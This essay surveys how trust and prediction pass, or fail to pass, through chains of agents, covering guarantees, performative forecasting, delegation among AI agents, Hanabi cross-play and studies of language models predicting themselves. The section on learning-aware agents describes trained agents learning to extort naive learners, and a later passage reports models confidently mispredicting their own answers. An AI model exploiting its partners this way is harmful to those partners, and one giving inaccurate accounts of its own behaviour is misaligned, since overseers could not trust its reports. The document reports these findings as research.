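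A guarantee lets A deal with C by relying on B, which A can already predict. *Using Local Guarantees to Extend the Reach of Trust* (Clarke, Christianson and Xiao, 2013) proposes that B promise to compensate A if C defaults. Suppose A gains 2 if C reciprocates and loses 4 if C doesn't. A pays B a fee of 1.2, and B promises to pay A 6 if C defaults. A then ends up with 0.8 in either case (2 − 1.2 or −4 + 6 − 1.2), so it no longer needs to forecast what C will do, only to be confident that B will pay. If C is 80% likely to reciprocate, B breaks even on average, and A gets what it would have expected without the guarantee if it had known that probability itself.

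In Clarke and colleagues' scheme, C usually pays the fee and also owes B a penalty for defaulting. B must compensate A whether or not C pays that penalty. Each agent deals only with its neighbours, so a guarantee can pass along a chain of any length, and A does not need to know who C is. One proposed use is to deter spam by requiring senders to have a guarantee that their email is wanted. Even a small penalty per message would ruin a business that depends on sending millions. Herald, Clarke and Christianson apply the same idea to the distribution of public keys, where it would compensate users instead of requiring them to trust a tree of authorities.

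Guarantees can give the agents bad incentives. If C owes B a penalty of 8 for defaulting and B owes A only 6, B gains 2 when C defaults, so B may guarantee someone unreliable. A can also cheat by claiming compensation for a default that never happened. The scheme has no one to settle such disputes, so B's main protection is to charge A's partners more or stop guaranteeing them.

In the third arrangement, B buys from C and sells to A, as a shop does. A and C never deal with each other, so neither has to predict the other. B takes the loss if C fails to deliver, and earns its profit by predicting C better than A can. But A still relies on C in Christianson's sense, because B may have nothing to sell if C doesn't deliver. The arrangement is also impossible when A and C have to do something together, such as carry a piano.

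An intermediary who connects everyone else also has great power. Alfano describes networks in which everyone has a link to one central person but not to one another, and notes that sexual predators and fraudsters often create them. The others cannot compare their experiences, so they don't find out what the central person is doing. Alfano suggests forming links with each other to help keep that person trustworthy. A and C may have the same reason to talk, even if B handles all their business.

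C can sometimes make itself predictable to A without B's help. In the first example of repeating patterns, A could have predicted C if C had always chosen L instead of repeating L, L, R. Being simpler can also benefit C. Suppose C gains 3 when A cooperates and loses 1 by reciprocating. If C decides case by case and A thinks C is only 60% likely to reciprocate, A doesn't cooperate and C gets nothing. If C always reciprocates and A knows this, A cooperates and C nets 2 each time.

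A must also be unable to profit from exploiting C's simple policy. PrudentBot exploits a program that cooperates with everyone, but tit-for-tat, which is nearly as simple, retaliates when its partner defects. A also cannot be sure from behaviour alone that C's policy is simple, because C may keep its promises while the stakes are low and break one when they are high.

### When a forecast changes what people do

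B's forecasts can also influence whether people cooperate. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, by Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), studies a game in which a group risks disaster unless enough of its members cooperate. Suppose three players each have 1 unit, and cooperating means giving up 0.2. If fewer than two cooperate, there is a 40% chance that the players lose their units. A player who cares only about its own payoff cooperates when it expects exactly one of the others to do so, because that is the only case in which its choice determines whether the group reaches two cooperators.

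Suppose that a forecaster announces what each player will do and that everyone believes it.

| Forecast | What the players do | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | Nobody cooperates | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate | Players 1 and 2 cooperate | 0.8, 0.8, 1 |
| Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |

The first two forecasts both come true, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the second, even though every player does better under it. A further weakness of scoring B is that a perfect score does not show that B chose the best forecast for the group.

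Trying to be accurate can even lead a forecaster to the bad outcome. Suppose it first announces that everyone will cooperate. Each player concludes that the other two are enough, and nobody cooperates. If the forecaster learns by predicting that everyone will repeat their last action, it next announces that nobody will cooperate. That forecast is correct and remains so. Góis and colleagues prove that when everyone belongs to one group, trusts the forecaster completely and more than one cooperator is needed, this way of learning leads to no cooperation with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows. Only a first forecast close to the required number of cooperators can prevent this, and in a large group a random forecast is unlikely to be that close.

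The players can also stop trusting a forecaster that makes mistakes. In simulations of 20 players on a network, each player compared the forecaster's record with that of its own expectations and gave more weight to whichever had done better. Forecasters trained only for accuracy produced very little cooperation, except when the required share of cooperators was 20% or 30%. Forecasters trained for the players' welfare achieved more cooperation but were less accurate. In one small network, the best strategy for welfare was to let trust decline for several rounds and then restore it with a correct forecast.

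The welfare-trained forecasters learned with access to the players' decision rules, an advantage a real intermediary would lack. Góis and colleagues also reject deliberately false forecasts as unethical. But when several forecasts would each come true, B cannot avoid influencing the outcome and must use some criterion other than accuracy to choose among them.

### Delegation among AI agents

The same problems arise when AI agents pass tasks to one another. Christianson's argument applies here because it does not clearly distinguish people from the automated agents that act for them. Suppose a traveller gives an AI agent a budget of $1,000 to arrange a trip, and the agent hands the hotel booking to another company's agent. The traveller approved the first agent but has never heard of the second.

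A digital credential can prove that the first agent authorised the second, but not that the second will do the job well. It can, however, limit the damage. If the first agent passes on its full authority, the second can lose all $1,000. If the credential covers only one hotel booking of up to $200, the traveller risks no more than $200. Limiting the possible loss also reduces the confidence needed to delegate. In the decision at the start of this section, cutting A's possible loss from 4 to 1 lowers the required probability from two-thirds to one-third. A chain of three 80% links then meets the requirement even in the worst case.

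The first agent could also vouch for the second, which in Alfano's account means accepting responsibility if the second fails. An AI agent with no money of its own can do this only if the company that runs it will pay. Under a chain of guarantees, the traveller would claim from the first agent's company, which would then claim from the second's. The traveller would not need to investigate the second agent, but would have to be confident that the first agent's company could pay and would accept that something had gone wrong.

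A good record is weak evidence if an agent can easily discard a bad record and start again. Christianson warns that it is often impossible to tell online whether two names belong to the same party, so an attacker who has lost everyone's trust can return under a new name. Trusting newcomers until they misbehave is therefore unsafe. The agents' errors may also be related. If both run on the same underlying model, they may misread a date in the same way, and the first agent will then approve the second one's mistaken booking. In that case, the first agent's approval adds little to the second agent's report.

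## What experiments with learning agents show

In the constructed examples, the agents' definitions determine who can predict whom. For agents that learn by trial and error, researchers have to measure it. The most direct test would be a table of how accurately each agent forecasts every other agent. We could then search it for triples in which prediction is not transitive. Here is such a table for the first example of repeating patterns, in the version where A always chooses L and C looks for the same ten patterns as B:

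| Forecaster | Long-run accuracy about A | Long-run accuracy about B | Long-run accuracy about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A could get 67% by always guessing L, so a real table would also need to show the accuracy of the best constant guess. A table of 21 agents contains 7,980 ordered triples, and some would seem to fail transitivity by chance, so researchers would have to retest the apparent failures on new data.

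No study appears to report this test. *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues, 2019) measured how accurately three forecasting agents predicted four opponents in five games. The forecasters never faced each other, so none could serve as B, which must be both forecaster and target.

The results show that accuracy depends on both the forecaster and the opponent. One forecaster made few mistakes about simple opponents but was wrong about tit-for-tat almost half the time in two of the games, because it ignored its own moves.

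Accurate forecasts could also lower an agent's payoff. In one game, two players get 4 and 1 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. The forecaster correctly predicted that a simpler learner would take the option worth 4, so it took the option worth 1.

### Extorting a learner

An agent can gain more by predicting how another agent will learn than by predicting its next move. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studies this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Naive learners adjust their policies after each episode to earn more, and treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Learning-aware agents remember many episodes, so they can see how their own moves change a naive learner's policy.

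In this version of the game, joint cooperation pays 1 each and joint defection pays 0. A player who defects alone gets 2 and the other loses 1. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described extortion strategies of this kind in 2012. To see how one works, suppose an extortioner chooses its probability of cooperating according to the previous round:

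- 80% if both cooperated
- 30% if only the extortioner cooperated
- 50% if only the learner cooperated
- 0% if both defected

With these constructed numbers, the long-run average payoffs are:

| How often the learner cooperates | Learner's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time, at random | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Always | 0.43 | 1.29 |

The learner does better the more it cooperates, so it learns to cooperate. But the extortioner always gets three times as much, and the learner never gets the payoff of 1 it would get if both cooperated.

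The learner may predict the extortioner's current policy perfectly and choose the best reply to it, but it is at a disadvantage because it does not consider how that policy might change. If the learner refused to cooperate, the extortioner would earn nothing and would have a reason to offer better terms.

Two extortioners are in this position when they meet. With the rule above, neither cooperates again once both have defected, so both end up with 0. Each could then gain by cooperating more, because the other's rule rewards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues took two learning-aware agents that had learned to extort naive learners and had them play each other. Both agents became cooperative.

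Cooperation also emerged in groups of both naive and learning-aware agents, but in groups of only learning-aware agents, everyone defected. The learning-aware agents updated their policies only after a long series of episodes, so they could not watch each other learn. Without naive learners in the group, they could not discover that their moves could influence what others learned.

Agents can cooperate even when their models of each other are inaccurate. In an earlier method, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent assumes that the other is about to take some naive learning steps. This assumption is false when both agents use the method. Meulemans and colleagues found that the agents still cooperated if they looked only a few steps ahead, but that they tried to extort each other and earned little if they looked further.

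The asymmetry does not always harm the naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which two players pick apples, which grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river. When paired with naive learners, their learning-aware agents earned about 60% more than agents trained with other methods. The naive learners also earned about 40% more, because the learning-aware agents did some of the cleaning.

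### Learning about a partner during the game

These experiments fixed in advance which agents were naive and which were learning-aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that one kind of agent can be both. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move based on everything that has happened so far in the game. A trained network can therefore adapt to its partner during a game while the network itself stays the same, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the network more slowly, over many games.

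Each game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent defined by five randomly chosen probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from an opponent's moves which kind it was.

The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods that Weis and colleagues tried, one of which draws on the theory of embedded Bayesian agents. Players who reason backwards from a known last round would defect in every round, but Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

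To find out why the agents cooperated, they separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple opponents. It learned to identify each one during the game and to move towards the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner's moves can be steered by them.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and further training reinforced the change.

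Agents that trained only with other learning agents learned to defect, since they didn't need to learn to identify their opponent. Agents that trained in the mixed group also defected when they were told about their opponent at the start of each game. They received the five probabilities for a simple opponent, or a label for another learning agent. An agent that already has this information doesn't have to adapt during the game, so its opponent has less opportunity to influence it.

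The second step comes close to testing a chain. The extortioner (A) learned to exploit the frozen agent (B), which had learned to adapt to simple opponents (C). The main results do not include games between A and C, although A would probably do well in them because its training began with records of games between simple opponents. The experiment also measured payoffs rather than forecasts, and every game had only two players.

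### Pairing agents that trained separately

In cross-play experiments, researchers pair agents that have not trained together. The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that cross-play is also an easy way to assess whether a training method might produce agents that can cooperate with people.

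Agents that train with copies of themselves often develop private conventions. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how the hint "blue" could come to mean "play your leftmost card". A partner that takes the hint literally will play the wrong card or none at all.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared several kinds of two-player Hanabi agents. They paired each with itself, with separately trained agents of the same kind, and with three outside bots. Two of these bots were trained on human games, and the third, Will-Hanabi, follows conventions that human players use.

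| Kind of agent | With itself | With separately trained agents of its kind | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play that rewards random moves | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the human conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
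| Hybrid | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning restricts how agents interpret each other's past moves, which discourages private conventions. The programs are code that a language model had two hours to write and test, and they played without its help. The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play but is penalized when its moves differ from those of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote using the human conventions.

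Agents can therefore cooperate almost perfectly with agents trained the same way and still fail with others. Agents trained by self-play with a reward for random moves score almost as well with separately trained agents of the same type as with their own training partners, but their score falls by more than half with bots trained on human games. A game scores zero if the players lose all their lives, so the lowest averages probably include many zeros.

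These scores also imply that compatibility is not transitive, although Chirra and colleagues do not discuss this. If two kinds of agent are compatible when they average at least 19 together, then off-belief agents are compatible with the bots trained on human games, those bots are compatible with the hybrid, and the hybrid is compatible with the Will-Hanabi bot. But off-belief agents average only 5.2 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

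The table does not include off-belief agents playing with the hybrid, but transitivity fails whatever they would score:

- If they are compatible, the hybrid is compatible with both off-belief agents and the Will-Hanabi bot, which are not compatible with each other.
- If they are not, the bots trained on human games are compatible with both off-belief agents and the hybrid, which are not compatible with each other.

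All four kinds also score at least 19 with themselves, so compatibility is a tolerance relation with overlapping groups. The argument works for any threshold above 5.2 and up to 19.7. It uses averages over several agents of each kind, so it may not hold for every agent. The scores measure how well agents play together, which depends on more than how well they predict each other.

Groups are more likely to be separate if each agent sticks to one convention. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes one agent that mostly hints at a playable card's number and another that mostly hints at its colour. Agents that could follow only one of these conventions would form two separate groups. An agent that could recognise either convention from the first few hints would belong to both.

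Some agents can establish a convention during play. Chirra and colleagues tested this in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which some kitchens require players to do this. In one such kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with themselves but −81 with separately trained agents. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172 in the corresponding pairings. Programs written by different language models also worked well together, especially those by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

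Language models do worse when they mistake an arbitrary convention for the natural one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested older models on small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If partners agree only half the time on what the light means, signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall always earns 5.

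Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it consistently used "on" to mean cat, but GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog when the two played together. Knowing that its partner was a copy didn't help GPT-5.2. It removed the wall about 75% of the time when it didn't know this. When it knew, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to tell which animal it was. A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, but in other games it stopped them from forming useful conventions.

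### Populations in which every pair can cooperate

An outsider may be unable to cooperate with a group even if all its members cooperate well with each other. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, prove a result of this kind for repeated two-player games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. They call a population socially intelligent if it meets two conditions:

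- Each member earns, on average, nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against its partner's actual moves.
- Any two members do nearly as well together as in some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game that no other equilibrium improves on.

In one example, an experienced surgeon and an inexperienced one each choose how fast to operate. Each gets a payoff of 7 if both are cautious, but they get only 4 and 2 if both are fast. Neither knows at first how experienced the other is. Members of a socially intelligent population could use a "handshake", in which their first few choices reveal their experience, and then settle on the best pair of strategies.

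Knowing that a population is socially intelligent is not enough to find a strategy that reliably cooperates with its members. For instance, the choices "fast, cautious" might signal experience in one population and inexperience in another, so an outsider who has seen neither population cannot tell what the signal means.

The outsider can learn by watching members deal with each other. Imitating them throughout would require exponentially growing amounts of data, because the outsider would have to know what a member does after every possible history. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the outsider can need much less data if it imitates a member only until it has identified its partner's type, then commits to a strategy suited to that type. A can therefore learn to cooperate with C by watching similar agents, without relying on a forecast from B.

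The definition allows overlapping populations. If B is compatible with both A and C, then {A, B} and {B, C} can each be socially intelligent even if A and C are incompatible. Compatibility doesn't guarantee cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, so two agents that always defect count as compatible.

### Language models that predict themselves and each other

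In other studies, researchers ask language models directly about their own behaviour or that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which one model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests the first model had information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

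According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers offer another explanation, which is that models generally predict similar models better and a model is most similar to itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether 21 open models had an advantage in predicting themselves. The study asked each model questions such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. In the grammar test, the correlation was never above 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. The correlation tended to be higher between similar models, but after allowing for similarity, models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

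This study covers every pair of models, so it comes closest to the table needed for a direct test. But it measured only how well one model's answers about language matched another's probabilities, and did not ask any model to predict another. If similarity determines how well models predict each other, some chains should fail, since similarity is not always transitive. But correlations of 0.25 are too weak to count as links in such a chain.

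*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asked models how changes to a question would affect their answers. In one example, a misleading statement added to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine out of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would use certain standard functions, but only one of five samples used them.

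Zeng and colleagues measured how much better a model did than a simple rule based on its overall behaviour, because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting no change. Training improved this measure in three model families.

Researchers have trained models to predict each other. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting how often Llama's answers would change. In a comparison between Qwen and GPT-OSS, however, models had an advantage in predicting themselves. The direction of prediction and the choice of models both matter, but these comparisons can't test transitivity because each involves only two models, and a test needs three.

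Predicting the result of a long calculation without carrying it out is a separate ability. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task in which a model must predict, without reasoning step by step, how it would resolve an ethical dilemma if it did reason that way. A model that fails might still predict itself perfectly if it had time to work through the dilemma.

None of these question sets measures whether one agent can learn to predict another through interaction. The model being predicted does not react to the forecasts, and the forecaster cannot correct its mistakes along the way. The forecaster may also score well because it knows how language models generally behave, without knowing anything about the particular model. The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment do learn about their partners as they play, but their payoffs don't show exactly what they predict. In a direct test, several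 learning agents could play a repeated game in pairs, each forecasting its partner's next move before every round. The score would count only forecasts from the later rounds, when the agents have had time to learn.
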